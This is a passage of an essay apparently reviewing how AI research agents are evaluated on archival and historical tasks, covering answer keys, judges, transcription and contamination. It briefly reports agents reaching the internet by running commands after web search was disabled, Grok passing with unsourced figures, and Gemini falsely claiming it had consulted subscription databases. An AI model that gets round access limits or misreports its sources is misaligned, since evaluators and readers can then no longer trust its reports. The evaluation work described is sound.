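Most of these scores come from a language model, not a historian. To choose the model, Gao and colleagues had six models and a group of historians mark the same 50 answers. DeepSeek-R1 agreed best with the historians, with an average correlation of 0.77, so its marks account for about 59% of the variation in theirs (0.77² = 0.59). Correlation does not measure leniency, because a judge that added ten points to every answer would correlate just as well. DeepSeek-R1 was also one of the models under test, and it came second with the standard prompt. Models may favour answers that resemble their own, and DeepSeek-R1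 led Gemini 3 Pro by only 0.2 points.

The people who wrote HistBench's questions checked 100 of the judge's decisions, including whether the sources were reliable and whether the reasoning supported the answer. Qiu and colleagues do not say how often the question writers disagreed with the judge. They also gave the judge conflicting instructions, to treat "any substantive error or omission as incorrect" but also to "tolerate substantive deviations from the correct answer".

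None of the three projects appears to report how often two historians gave the same answer the same mark, so the evidence on agreement is indirect. Historians with reference works earned 61% of the points in rubrics that other specialists had written, so either they missed a lot or they disagreed with the rubric writers about what a good answer needs. In the *Shiji* test, one person's dates overlapped with the experts' agreed dates by 81%, and by 67% when the evidence came from two biographies.

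It is hard to tell whether DeepSeek-R1's correlation of 0.77 is good without knowing how closely historians agree with each other. Suppose two historians' marks correlate at *r* and differ only because of independent errors of the same size. Even a perfect judge, which always gave the mark a large panel of historians would settle on, would then correlate with either historian at only √*r*. If *r* were 0.6, this limit would be 0.77, and no judge could do better than DeepSeek-R1 did. If *r* were 0.9, the limit would be 0.95, well above DeepSeek-R1's result. Having a second historian mark the same 50 answers would be enough for a first estimate of *r*.

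## How is the correct answer established when the sources contain errors?

Historians can disagree about a plain figure as well as an argument, because sources contain mistakes. A government printer might set the wrong digit, or a mason might miscount the days his men worked. Anyone writing an answer key for such a source first has to decide whether a faithful copy of the mistake counts as correct.

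### Three possible keys

An answer key can record what the page says, what the clerk should have written, or what actually happened. For most entries the three are the same. They differ in one of the 70 questions in *TreasuryQA Bench*, which asks how much the Census Bureau's net outlays on salaries and expenses changed between fiscal years 1979 and 1980. The 1979 volume gives a subtotal of $50,521,194.74, but the account's own rows add up to $50,531,194.75. Subtracting the amount withdrawn from the appropriation also gives the higher figure. The 1980 outlays were $55,134,857.17, so the possible keys are:

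- **What the page says:** (55,134,857.17 − 50,521,194.74) / 50,521,194.74 = 9.13%.
- **What the clerk should have written:** (55,134,857.17 − 50,531,194.75) / 50,531,194.75 = 9.11%.
- **What happened:** unknown. If someone had entered a payment under the wrong year, the rows and the corrected subtotal would agree with each other and both would be wrong. Only other records, such as the bureau's own books, could reveal that.

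The benchmark's key is 9.11%. Of 30 attempts, 17 gave that answer and eight gave 9.13%.

Griesshaber and Streb made the opposite choice with the German patents. Patent office clerks occasionally gave two patents the same number, and Griesshaber and Streb kept the duplicates because they did not want to invent numbers. Their choice makes sense because there is usually nothing on the page from which to work out the correct patent number, whereas a wrong subtotal can be corrected using a sum. But because some patents share a number, a researcher who uses the numbers to link the dataset to another one may join the wrong records.

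Sometimes a page contradicts itself and contains nothing that resolves the contradiction. Kempster's tally, for example, shows five days, but his payment covers six. Test writers could fairly ask how many days the tally shows, but a question about how many days he worked would be fair only if "it cannot be determined from the book" were an acceptable answer.

### A faint digit from 1945

In the question about the states' unemployment accounts, which Tambi and colleagues label P092, the scan causes the trouble. The correct figure has a faint 8, which more than half of the attempts misread as a 6. The table contains enough other numbers to settle the digit in three ways:

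1. Receipts minus withdrawals: 9,010,689,947.62 − 2,331,391,540.17 = 6,679,298,407.45.
2. The total for all accounts minus the railroad account: 7,315,691,196.62 − 636,392,789.17 = 6,679,298,407.45.
3. The sum of the 51 state and territorial balances: 6,679,298,407.45.

If the digit were a 6, all three results would be $2,000 too high. The calculations use different cells, so misreadings are very unlikely to make them agree to the cent. Their agreement shows what the table's compilers meant to print, but not that the compilers' data were right, because the results would still agree if the Treasury had failed to record a withdrawal.

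Tambi and colleagues also had to make sure an agent could find the answer. For three questions, including this one, they could not read the figure in any copy scanned at 60 pixels per inch, so they replaced the page with a sharper image.

### Keys that a program computes

Tambi and colleagues built their answer keys without typing any in by hand. They started with a script that searched 206,820 tables in Databricks' parsed text for figures that a table's own totals could confirm, and it found 201. They then gave language-model agents 110 candidates, 90 from this list and 20 from existing OfficeQA questions, and the agents dropped 40 that did not hold up.

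For each of the other 70, an agent wrote a question and a program that reads the figures from the documents and computes the answer. The program adds dollar amounts in exact cents, rounds only at the end, and checks the result against the table's totals.

The agent then listed known wrong answers, plausible mistakes such as a misread digit or a figure from the neighbouring row. Two of the five for P092 are the total including the railroad account and $6,209,588,494.49, which leaves out the fund's earnings. The program checks that all the listed answers fall outside the accepted range, which for P092 is one dollar either side of the key. Some document benchmarks accept answers within 1%. For P092, that would be about $67 million either way, enough to accept every wrong number the agents gave.

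The lists predicted agents' mistakes poorly. Agents gave only 20 of the 303 listed answers, and 29 of the 38 most widely shared wrong numbers were not on any list. The narrow ranges rejected those numbers anyway. The lists are therefore more useful for testing whether a range is too wide than for predicting mistakes.

In seven of the 70 questions, including the one about the Census Bureau, the printed figure contradicts its own table. Tambi and colleagues used the totals from the tables as the correct answers for all seven. Agents answered these questions correctly in 24% of attempts, compared with 41% for the rest. In 30 failed replies, the agent's own check had pointed to the correct figure, but the agent reported the printed one. Claude Opus 5.5 stated this choice in its reply, writing, "My answer uses the printed figure."

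Some of these failures may reflect a different interpretation of the question. The instructions required agents to base every figure on the documents and to use the latest revision, but they didn't mention misprints. A historian who wanted a faithful transcript would prefer the printed figure. Adding a sentence to the instructions to request the corrected figure would show how many of the agents could have given it if they had known to.

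Another weakness is that model agents, mostly running on Claude Opus 5.5, checked the answer keys against the scans. Tambi and colleagues reviewed the findings, but no outside expert in government accounts did. Opus also had the highest score on the benchmark, so if it made the same misreading when checking the keys and when taking the test, its wrong answer would be marked correct. The arithmetic makes this unlikely for the figures, but it can't detect an ambiguous question. Tambi and colleagues found one question with a second reasonable reading that is marked wrong under their key, though accepting it would not change the ranking.

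### When to use a language model as the judge

A short program can check whether a number falls within a range. Tambi and colleagues also gave the same answer keys to an LLM judge, which passed 32 wrong answers. If the judge marked all 2,100 attempts, these mistakes would raise the average score by only 1.5 percentage points. But most of the wrong answers were one digit off, and the benchmark is designed to catch such near misses.

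The most likely explanation is that a model judging overall similarity treats two 12-digit numbers as the same answer when they differ by only one digit. Judges also seem to lean towards accepting answers. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of smaller models as judges, found that about 60–65% of the three best judges' mistakes were accepting a wrong answer, and the rest were rejecting a right one.

Judges can also be too strict when the reference answer differs from the one they would give. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told 13 judges to grade by the new reference. Half of the answers matched it, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On science questions with a randomly chosen replacement, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. The judges often rejected answers that matched the reference, apparently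 because they relied on what they had learned in training. The problem almost disappeared when the new reference matched the answer the judge itself would give.

This probably doesn't explain the 32 mistakes, since a judge is unlikely to have learned an obscure Treasury balance. It matters more for historical answer keys that correct a familiar figure. A judge that had learned Gilboy's wage rates might mark Stephenson's lower rates as wrong, even when they are in the key. Newer judges may be less prone to this, as GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3% in the same test.

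Judges are still useful when correct answers can take many forms. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a benchmark of exam questions, includes 95,072 model replies to questions with whole-number answers. Fixed rules could extract a final answer from only 74% of them, so the rest had to be marked another way. Where both methods worked, the judge agreed with the rules 99.31% of the time. It was more lenient in 351 of the 483 disagreements (73%) and stricter in the other 132. *KCSAT-ML* interprets this as no systematic tendency to accept or reject, but a slight leniency seems more likely given the imbalance, unless the rules often extracted the wrong number.

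The same division of labour would suit archival tests. A program can mark sums, dates and reference numbers, while a judge marks descriptions and names with several spellings. The evaluator can then run the judge on the answers the program has marked to see how often the judge is wrong.

### Records that the annotators missed

People who build an answer key by hand also make mistakes. For the French trade directories, Chronos-Extract returned 144 records that were not in the key. Hufe and colleagues found that most of them were real entries the annotators had skipped.

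Gaps like these in the key lower the measured precision, because real records count as errors. Across the directories and the German patents, 10,096 returned records matched the key. Another 147 did not, including three from the patents. Counting all of these as errors gives

10,096 / (10,096 + 147) = 98.6%.

If all 144 records from the directories were real, precision would be 10,240 / 10,243, or more than 99.9%. The true figure is probably a little lower, because the system also appeared to miss 23 directory records, and some of these may be among the 144 in a form too garbled to match. If all 23 are, then 121 of the 144 are new and precision is 99.7%. The apparent error rate of 1.4% would then be about five times the actual rate.

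On the same assumption, the directories contain 8,886 records, of which the annotators missed 1.4% and the system failed to read 0.3% well enough to match. Neither percentage includes records that both missed. A perfect system would have a precision of only 98.6% when scored against the original key. A comparison between two very good systems could therefore depend mostly on which one happened to skip the same entries as the annotators.

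Griesshaber and Streb likewise discovered their assistants' mistakes by comparing the assistants' entries with the model's. Using a model to find errors in the key is sensible, but it can bias the score. An evaluator who rechecks the key only where a model disagrees with it will find the human errors that lower the model's score. Any mistake that the human and the model both made will stay in the key and count as a correct answer. To find these shared mistakes, the evaluator also has to recheck some entries on which the model and the key agree.

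### Two readers and an adjudicator

The traditional safeguard is double transcription, in which two people copy the same page separately and a third, the adjudicator, settles the differences. In *DDVR-Net* (2026), a study of damaged historical documents, two trained annotators labelled every page independently, and a senior expert resolved their disagreements using fixed guidelines.

The study measured how often the annotators agreed on each character before the expert stepped in. It used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

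κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₒ* is the share of cases in which the annotators agreed, and *pₑ* is the share in which they would have agreed by chance. Their kappa was 0.91. If chance agreement was below 10%, as is likely with a full alphabet, the two trained annotators disagreed on 8 or 9% of the characters. A small difference between two models' scores on those pages might therefore depend on which readings the adjudicator preferred.

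Agreement should be measured before anyone makes corrections. *KhatianDoc* (Hasan, Ratul and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from 107 handwritten land records from Bangladesh. The records give ownership shares in a base-16 system of fractions that none of the OCR software tried could read, so people copied every field from the scans. A lawyer with experience in land law then reviewed each transcription.

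Hasan and colleagues report complete agreement between the lawyer's review and the corrected transcriptions, but this does not show how many mistakes the lawyer found. Someone who starts from another person's transcript may also accept a reading that they would have questioned if they had transcribed the document themselves. The lawyer's expertise is still valuable, because a misread fraction changes how much land each person owns.

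Double transcription is expensive. In *Double Triangle Annotation*, Yi (2026) tried to automate most of it. Two models from different companies read a page, and the software accepts every field on which they agree. A person settles the rest. A second pair of models and a second person repeat the process, and a final reviewer resolves any remaining differences. Yi tested this on a page from an 1887 directory of French doctors, which two people had also transcribed without a model's help. Of about 380 fields, the first person had to look at 70, the second 100 and the reviewer 16. The final version had a word error rate of 0.3%.

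The method relies on models making different mistakes. If their errors are independent, the chance that two models are both wrong about a field is the product of their error rates. Yi's error rates for the first pair are 8.7% and 4.4%, which gives 0.38%. Multiplying this by the result for the second pair gives an expected rate of about one wrong field in 27,000, but the actual rate was two in about 380. Human slips contributed to both errors, but faint print had also misled several models in the same way.

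In one case, the accent in the name Douvillé was a barely visible dot. Three models left it out, and the fourth skipped the whole entry. In the other, the page has "Taibout" with a hyphen in the middle, and three of the four models wrote "Taitbout". The word appears to be a street name, though Yi calls it a misread surname. It comes just before the number 83, where these entries give the doctor's address, and there is a rue Taitbout in Paris. The models may well have written the spelling the printer should have used, which is an error only if the answer key records the text as printed.

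Yi later applied the method to a benchmark of 13,595 fields. A person checked 60 randomly chosen fields on which the models had agreed and found no errors. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because if 5% of such fields were wrong, a sample of 60 would still contain no errors about one time in 20. Yi had also filtered out 150 of the 210 columns because the models often disagreed on them. The remaining columns are easier to annotate accurately, but testing only on them will make the directory look easier to read than it is.

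### What counts as one record or one person

Two careful readers can copy a page identically and still disagree about what to count on it. Kwok (2026) argues in *Benchmarking and the Construction of Entities in the Humanities* that benchmarking in the humanities increasingly begins with deciding what the entities are.

The German patent registers show how much this can affect a score. On 18 of the 41 test pages, an entry starts at the bottom of one column and ends at the top of the next. When Griesshaber and Streb counted the two halves as separate entries, 96.9% of the extracted entries matched the key. When they joined the halves, without having the model reread any pages, 99.5% matched.

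Deciding whether two records refer to the same person is harder. *Digitising Death* (McShane, Rincon-Yanez and colleagues, 2026) uses Irish funeral entries from the late 16th to the early 18th century. One entry records that Mary, Lady Tyrell, who died in December 1604, was the daughter of Walter Segrave, an alderman and mayor of Dublin. Another records the death in May 1608 of Ales, also the daughter of a Walter Segrave who held those offices. An answer key that treats each mention as a separate person would list two Walter Segraves. Matching mentions to people would probably reduce them to one, which would make the two women sisters, although neither entry says so.

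A transcription error can also remove a person's name from a record. Transkribus read "Ales" as "Also", so the entry no longer names the woman it is about.

Even spelling requires a decision. In one entry the scribe split the place name Stabannan across two lines as "Staba: nan". McShane and colleagues joined it as "Stabanan", so a model that copied the manuscript exactly would not match their key. They acknowledge this and say that no transcription can be fully authoritative. They also ran their name-recognition software on five versions of the same 12 entries to see how much transcription quality affects its results.

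Modern print can be just as ambiguous. Stanford RCpedia's *LLM Benchmarks for Researchers* describes a project that asked models for the first programme in old television listings. For one listing, the answer could be "Baywatch Hawaii", the same title with the name of the episode, or both followed by codes for repeats and captions. The project team kept a separate answer key for each version of the prompt, so a model would not lose marks for following its instructions.

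These decisions are difficult to reconstruct later. *Are We There Yet?* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a project that merged five large datasets on early modern English poetry. The team had to remove duplicates while preserving the scribes' original spelling, which meant deciding when two differently spelled entries were the same. They built the process quickly and did not benchmark it, and McCarthy says that benchmarking it is no longer feasible.

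### A procedure for sources without totals

Most letters, registers and minutes have no column of figures that adds up. The experience of these projects suggests the following procedure for building a key from them:

1. **Write the rules first.** Before anyone reads a page, decide whether the key will record the text as it stands or a corrected version, and store both if possible. Define a record and a person, and say how to treat abbreviations, split words and illegible passages. Tell the agents the same rules.

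2. **Have two people transcribe every page separately.** Neither should see the other's work or a model's output. Publish their rate of agreement for each field before any corrections, because near-perfect agreement on names can hide frequent disagreement on dates.

3. **Give the differences to a third person.** The adjudicator should work from the image and note the reason for each decision. If the image supports two readings, the key should accept both. If nobody can read the word, the correct answer is "illegible". In the television test, Stanford RCpedia reports, GPT-5 followed an instruction not to guess and scored zero, while models that invented a title earned partial credit for letters that happened to match.

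4. **Look for other regularities.** Patent numbers run in sequence, and the registers list technical classes in order, so an entry for class 17d that comes after 17e needs a second look. Another document may describe the same event, as the cathedral's accounts do for Kempster's men. If the two conflict, record the conflict, because the second document may be the one that is wrong.

5. **Recheck a random sample of the fields on which both readers agreed.** Use the original page or a sharper scan, since a third reader with the same faint image may make the same mistake. About 600 fields without an error are enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 0.5% of the agreed fields are wrong.

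6. **Use the agents' answers to test the key.** Check every extra record and every "wrong" answer that several agents share, along with a random sample of the answers that the key marked as correct. If the key changes, score all the systems again and publish the old and new results together.

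## How can evaluators tell research from memory or a looked-up answer?

Even a perfect answer key shows only whether an agent's answer is right, not where it came from. An agent that gives the correct balance of the states' unemployment accounts in 1945 may have found the volume and worked out the faint digit, memorised the figure in training, or copied it from a website. All three get the same mark, but only the first is evidence that the agent could handle a ledger nobody has published.

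### Three kinds of leak

The mildest leak happens when the model's training data included the ledger, or a book that quotes it, but not the test. The leak is worse if the training data also included the test's questions and answers, which is a risk for any benchmark that has been public for a while. Both are forms of contamination. An agent with internet access can also find the answer during the test, even if the answer wasn't in the training data.

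*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an open-source agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, found answers online to six sets of medical questions. On MedMCQA, an older set that exam-preparation sites have copied widely, the agent could retrieve the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. It got 97.5% of those right, compared with 84.4% when its search turned up sites linked to benchmarks but no leaked text. A 13-point advantage on a quarter of the questions adds about three points to the overall score, close to the paper's reported maximum inflation of 4%.

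The effect is small because the agent could already answer most of these questions. On a harder set, MedXpertQA, the same comparison gives 72.7% against 44.3%, though the agent found the answer to only 22 of those questions. Archival questions are usually hard, so leaked answers could raise an agent's score a lot.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues also count it as a leak when an agent finds the passage a question came from, even if the page doesn't give the answer. That rule makes sense for a medical exam but not for an archival test, where finding the passage is the task. Evaluators of archival work have to distinguish pages that are evidence from pages that contain someone else's solution.

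### Famous archives and obscure ones

Models are most likely to answer from memory when the questions come from famous archives, because the contents are so widely copied. US Treasury statistics, for example, appear in databases, textbooks and articles as well as in the original volumes. While building *OfficeQA Pro*, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues found that some models could give the average forward rate implied by 10-year and 30-year Treasury yields in December 1995, to the nearest hundredth, without looking anything up. Archives also tend to digitise their most popular records first, so the sources that are easiest to put in a test are often the ones models have memorised best.

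An agent is less likely to have memorized or looked up the contents of an obscure ledger, but the answer key is also less certain. If only one historian has ever transcribed the ledger, evaluators can't check for mistakes against a second publication and have to pay for independent transcriptions.

A table with totals can offer some of both advantages. Few people have reason to quote the 1945 subtotal for unemployment accounts, but an evaluator can confirm it using the table's own arithmetic. Evaluators can also ask for an answer that has to be calculated. For most questions in *TreasuryQA Bench*, a program checks that no document in the archive prints the answer, so an agent can't copy it from another volume. A model could still remember two figures and subtract them.

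### The closed-book baseline

The simplest check for memory is a closed-book baseline, the model's score when it has no documents and no search. In *OfficeQA Pro*, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all scored below 5% from memory, and below 3% when only exact answers counted. With web search but without the supplied documents, all three scored below 12%.

Remembered answers therefore explain very little of the 48.1% that Claude's agent scored when it had the PDFs. Memory may still have helped, however. When answers within 5% of the correct value counted, the closed-book scores rose to between 17% and 24%. An approximate figure from memory can help a model catch errors such as taking a number from the wrong row or confusing thousands with millions.

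A model may also have learned a publication's layout and conventions in training. A model trained on many issues of the *Treasury Bulletin*, for example, may have learned which table reports defence spending and that the yearly totals are for fiscal years. This would improve its score when it is given the documents but not its closed-book score, and would not help with a mason's day book. To estimate how much it helps, an evaluator could compare the same agent's scores on a familiar publication and an unfamiliar one, using equally clear scans and equally difficult questions.

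The baseline was low partly because Opsahl-Ong and colleagues had removed every question that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.1 could answer from memory. They note that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 can answer some questions that the earlier models could not. Evaluators therefore have to measure the baseline again for each new model.

The web figure needs more caution. Each model had only a single call, with a limit of 50,000 tokens. Search raised GPT-5.4's score from less than 1% to 11.3%, but Opus 4.6 reached the limit before giving a final answer in about 80% of cases. An agent with more time might have found far more, since the *Bulletin* is online. The questions and answers are also online, in a public file on GitHub. None of the three models referred to that file, which is reassuring about those runs, but a better searcher might find it.

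Other search tests have much higher baselines. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that one model, MiniMax M2.5, answered 44.5% of the questions in BrowseComp, a test of web research, with no tools. The agent in *CORE* scored under 5% without tools on BrowseComp-Plus, which is built from the same test. Some of the difference comes from the models and some from the scoring, because *LiveBrowseComp* reports pass@4, which allows four attempts per question. The six models in one of its comparisons averaged 26.1% on that measure, which could mean as little as 7% per attempt. A closed-book baseline is only useful if it allows the same number of attempts as the score it is compared with.

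### Taking the evidence away

An evaluator can also leave the search tools in place and remove the documents that contain the answer. *LiveBrowseComp* did this with BrowseComp-Plus, leaving only irrelevant and misleading documents in the collection. The six models averaged 26.1% with no tools and 6.2% when searching this collection. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%.

The paper concludes that agents use search mainly to confirm claims they have already generated. More than half of their queries came from the model's own reasoning rather than from a retrieved document. When agents did retrieve supporting evidence, they used it less than a third of the time.

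The evidence on unused documents is worrying, but the fall in scores is harder to interpret. The paper argues that a good agent should keep a plausible answer when its search finds nothing, whereas a historian might prefer it to drop a remembered answer that the archive doesn't support. Historians also search for things they expect to exist, so starting from a hypothesis isn't a fault.

The same check would take little work for an archival benchmark. The evaluator removes every volume that contains the answer and runs the agent again. Any answer that is still correct must have come from memory, a leak or a lucky guess.

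### What an audit found

Tambi and colleagues turned off web search for *TreasuryQA Bench*, but the agents could still reach the internet by running commands. The researchers couldn't cut the connection completely because the document reader ran on Reducto's servers, so they checked all 27 passing attempts that had reached an outside site. Thirteen had used outside figures, from another copy of a volume, a statute or the benchmark's own materials, and the researchers reclassified them as failures.

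Leaving them in would have raised the average score by only 0.6 percentage points. The audit is still valuable because without it nobody would have known the effect was so small. Restricting agents to the sites they need would have prevented the problem.

It is less clear that all 13 deserved to fail. Copying from the benchmark's own materials is a shortcut, but a careful historian who can't read a scan will look for a better copy. Tambi and colleagues did this when they replaced three unreadable pages with sharper images from a public copy. Their rule is right for testing whether an agent can read the supplied scans, but would be wrong for testing whether it can find out what the government spent.

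Checking which sites an agent visited doesn't show whether it answered from memory. In four of Grok's attempts, the figures did not appear in anything it had read, but the attempts passed because the grader checks only the number. Evaluators could prevent this by requiring the file and page for every figure and checking that the agent opened that page.

### New, altered and private questions

Hutchinson found that scores dropped on decontaminated history tests, but the tests also differed in other ways, so the drop can't be used to measure how much contamination matters. A clean test can also become contaminated later. *Large Language Models' Expert-Level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)* (Hauser, Kondor and colleagues, 2024) introduced questions that may be in the training data of models trained since then.

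Changing the questions within one test gives a better comparison. *TreasuryQA Bench* adapts 15 of its 70 questions from OfficeQA Pro V2, asking for a different quantity from the same documents. Agents solved these about as often as the new questions, so there is no sign that exposure to the originals helped. With only 15 adapted questions, though, a modest advantage could go unnoticed.

Altering the documents is riskier. If an evaluator changes a mason's pay from 30 pence to 36, they must also change the weekly total and any other account that records the pay. Otherwise the agent may correctly conclude that the altered figure is a mistake. Removing names makes a remembered answer harder to recognise, but it also makes the task less like real research, because historians use names to connect one document with another.

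Evaluators can also write questions about facts that are too new for a model to know. Each of the 335 questions in *LiveBrowseComp* depends on information published in the 90 days before the benchmark was built. Every model scored below 2% from memory, and scores with search were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp. People needed about the same effort on both tests, which suggests that the lower scores are not simply due to harder questions.

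The main burden is human labour. Three people tried each question, and it stayed in the test only if none of them solved it within 30 minutes. For the 335 questions that were kept, this check alone works out to about 500 hours. The questions also go out of date as developers train new models.

Keeping questions private slows this down. Tambi and colleagues published three worked examples and kept the other 67 questions private, because anyone who had the questions could work out the answers and publish them. The scans are available on request, so a developer can still train a model on the documents. The main drawback is that outsiders can't check the answer keys and have to trust the evaluator, who may also have a product to sell.

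### Searching only the past

Suppose a historian publishes the identity of an unknown letter-writer in October 2026. An evaluator could ask an agent to identify the writer using only pages from before October. The agent could use the scholarship available to the historian but could not look up the result.

Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, built a system of this kind, FABench, to test forecasts. It has 287 questions set as of 1 July 2026, when the answers were not yet public. One is whether the first estimate of UK economic growth for April to June would be higher than the 0.6% first published for the previous quarter. June had ended by then, but the estimate did not come out until 13 August. The date limit applies to when the answer was published, not when the event happened. In archival work, a ledger from 1709 would therefore count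 as new if it first went online in 2027.

Half of each list of search results comes from an offline archive of about 20.1 million news pages saved before 1 July and 684 Wikipedia articles as they stood before that date. These documents cannot contain anything written later. The ranking uses only these documents, so later events cannot push a page up the list.

The other half comes from the live web, where leaks are harder to stop:

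- An old web address may now show new text. The system therefore fetches each page as it is today, and a language model judges whether all of it was public before the date.
- A search engine's titles and summaries may reflect later events, so the agent never sees them.
- A page may rank highly today because of something that happened later. The date filter doesn't correct for this.
- A filter that knows the answer can distort the evidence. Another system, Agentic Time Machine, shows its filter the answer, and the filter withheld a genuine prediction because it had turned out to be correct. In an archival test, a filter like that might remove the very document that names the letter-writer. FABench's reviewer sees neither the question nor the answer.

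The reviewer withheld 16.0% of 302,561 pages. To check it, Wang, Wang and Deng had the same model review 3,087 pages again with more reasoning. The second review found 14 leaked pages (0.5%) that the first had missed. The 3,087 pages came from searches on only 100 questions, so there was about one leaked page for every seven questions. Both reviews may also have missed the same leaks.

Comparing scores is a better check, because the offline archive should not leak. The score is 100 × (1 − √*B*), where *B* is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one that always forecasts 50% scores 50.

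| Model | No search | Offline archive only | Screened web only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 54.3 | 57.6 | 58.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.8 | 57.2 | 58.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 57.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 51.4 | 56.4 | 57.8 |

All eight models tested scored slightly higher with the web than with the archive, but never by more than 1.5 points. Some of that lead must come from legitimate pages that the archive lacks, so leaks probably had little effect.

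No filter can remove what a model learned in training. The evaluator has to choose a date after the training data ends, but developers don't always disclose when that is. Wang, Wang and Deng had to estimate it for several models. The best score without search was only five points above constant guessing, which is reassuring. Evaluators can instead use point-in-time models, which learn only from text written before a chosen date. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), a benchmark for testing investment strategies on past data, includes such models. They remove the problem, but evaluators can learn little from them about the commercial models that historians are likely to use.

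The answer key needs a date as well. In that benchmark, reviewers required evidence that each answer was the value first released, not a later revision. The Treasury's figures need the same check, because an agent limited to documents from before September 2010 can't know about a correction published that month.

Screening the web pages for all of FABench's runs cost about $1,200, which is affordable. Coverage is a bigger problem because the offline archive contains only English-language news and selected Wikipedia articles. An archival version would need dated copies of catalogues, digitised collections and scholarly publications. The live half of the search also can't be repeated exactly, and the whole question set expires once developers train models on text from after its date.

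### How unpublished sources wear out

Unpublished documents avoid most of these problems. If a ledger has never left its box and nobody has quoted it, no model can have memorised it and no website can supply the answer. But the evaluator has to get permission, photograph the pages and pay people to transcribe them. Even then, the ledger may work as a clean test only for a short time.

Once an archive puts the scans online, an agent with web access can find them. Existing models weren't trained on the scans, so the evaluator can keep using the test with web access turned off or limited to pages published before the scans. This stops working when developers train new models on the scans, or on transcripts and articles based on them.

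Sending the pages to a model provider creates a different risk, because the provider could train on them even if they never appear online. To test a commercial model, the evaluator has to upload the documents to the company that runs it or to a hosting service. The agents in *TreasuryQA Bench* ran through Amazon Bedrock, Google's Gemini API, Baseten and Fireworks, so its private questions passed through all four. A contract can forbid a provider to keep or train on the material, but the evaluator usually can't check whether the provider complies. If one company did train on it, its next model would have an unfair advantage over rival models. Running an open-weight model on the evaluator's own computers avoids this risk, but the strongest models are not open-weight.

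Evaluators therefore need a steady supply of new documents, which digitisation projects could provide. The National Archives and the University of Oldenburg will be scanning papers from captured ships until 2037. If they lent evaluators a small part of each batch before publishing it, the evaluators could test every new generation of models on letters that had never been online.

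## How can a test include sources that are paywalled, restricted or only on paper?

An evaluator can photograph an unpublished letter and give it to an agent. This keeps the test uncontaminated, but it does part of the historian's job for the agent, which no longer has to work out that the letter exists, ask for it or wait for it. Most tests skip these steps by using only open digital sources. Such tests are cheap to run and easy to repeat, but they reward agents for using whatever is easiest to reach and don't measure whether agents notice what they have not seen.

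### What open sources leave out

Finn and Khosrowi's *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of ‘instant history’* discusses chatbots such as those of the European Parliament's archives and the National Library of Luxembourg. These tools find passages in an index of digitised documents and write an answer from them, so they can use only what the archive has digitised, usually a small part of its holdings. Someone who asks "What was the Maastricht Treaty?" and gets an answer with references may assume that the whole archive supports it.

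Finn and Khosrowi note that some answers include a statement that they depend only on the selected documents. They did not test how users understand these answers, so it is unclear how many people the tools mislead. But their concern also applies to benchmarks, because an agent that mistakes the digitised documents for the whole archive loses no marks if the answer key comes from the same documents. Even a good scan can hide evidence, such as a change in ink colour that shows when somebody added an entry.

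More open sources would not necessarily fix this, because the gaps are not random. Archives digitise their popular records first, and open-access papers are also a biased sample. *Artificial Intelligence Algorithms for Early Detection and Risk Stratification*, a review of diabetes research that used only open-access papers, notes that authors or their institutions often pay to make a paper free to read. Its sample therefore probably favours well-funded research from rich countries, as would a larger sample chosen the same way.

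In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of agents a research topic and access to literature, and the agents chose their own problems from the papers they had collected. Papers the agents could not obtain contributed nothing. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that a paywall used to slow research down but now removes a paper from much of it.

This argument draws on their own experience in optimisation and the physical sciences, and it may be too strong. Many paywalled papers have a free abstract or a copy on the author's website, and other papers may describe their results. Their point about originality is harder to answer. An agent's claim that a result is new shows only that it found nothing similar in the literature it could reach. For example, an agent may claim to be the first to identify who wrote an anonymous letter because it missed a paywalled article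 that named the writer decades ago.

### How much paywalled work do research tools use?

Several people have looked at the citations in reports by deep-research tools, which are agents that search for sources and write a literature review. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa, 2026) examines Asta, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI. Asta can search about 108 million abstracts but the full text of only about 12 million papers, all open access. In the study's first round of ten questions, it retrieved 2,492 passages from the open-access collection and 110 abstracts. Paywalled papers could therefore appear only among the abstracts, which made up about 4% of the retrieved material.

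In *Deep research and open access*, Wheeler (2025) sorted the 77 citations in a Google Gemini report on stress among police officers. Thirty-nine were open peer-reviewed papers, 23 were open reports and five were web pages. The other ten were peer-reviewed papers for which Gemini seemed to have only the abstract. Almost none of the 77 came from the major criminology journals, though Wheeler does not know this topic well and says those journals may not have published relevant work. *Open access, generative artificial intelligence, and the criminology evidence base* (Jacques et al., 2026) reports tests of tools from three companies and likewise concludes that paywalled research is more likely to be ignored.

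To measure the bias from citation counts, an evaluator also needs to know how much of the relevant literature is open. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026), which describes a research system limited to open-access papers, cites estimates that 46–50% of new papers are open, with shares above 80% in astronomy and below 10% in chemical engineering. Some of these estimates date from 2018, so the shares may have risen. A report with 80% open citations could be unbiased in one field and badly skewed in another.

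Specialists can see what is missing from a review in their own field. In *Peer-reviewed by human experts*, Morrone, Hortobágyi and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a review of how training one limb strengthens the other. Experts found that it omitted the most influential studies in subscription journals. The prompt had asked for sources from databases including Scopus and Web of Science, which require subscriptions. Gemini wrote that supplementary databases had been "considered or implicitly covered", but the experts concluded that it had not accessed them. This claim is worse than the omissions, because a reader who trusts it has no reason to look for the missing studies. This was a single review, written in April 2025, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

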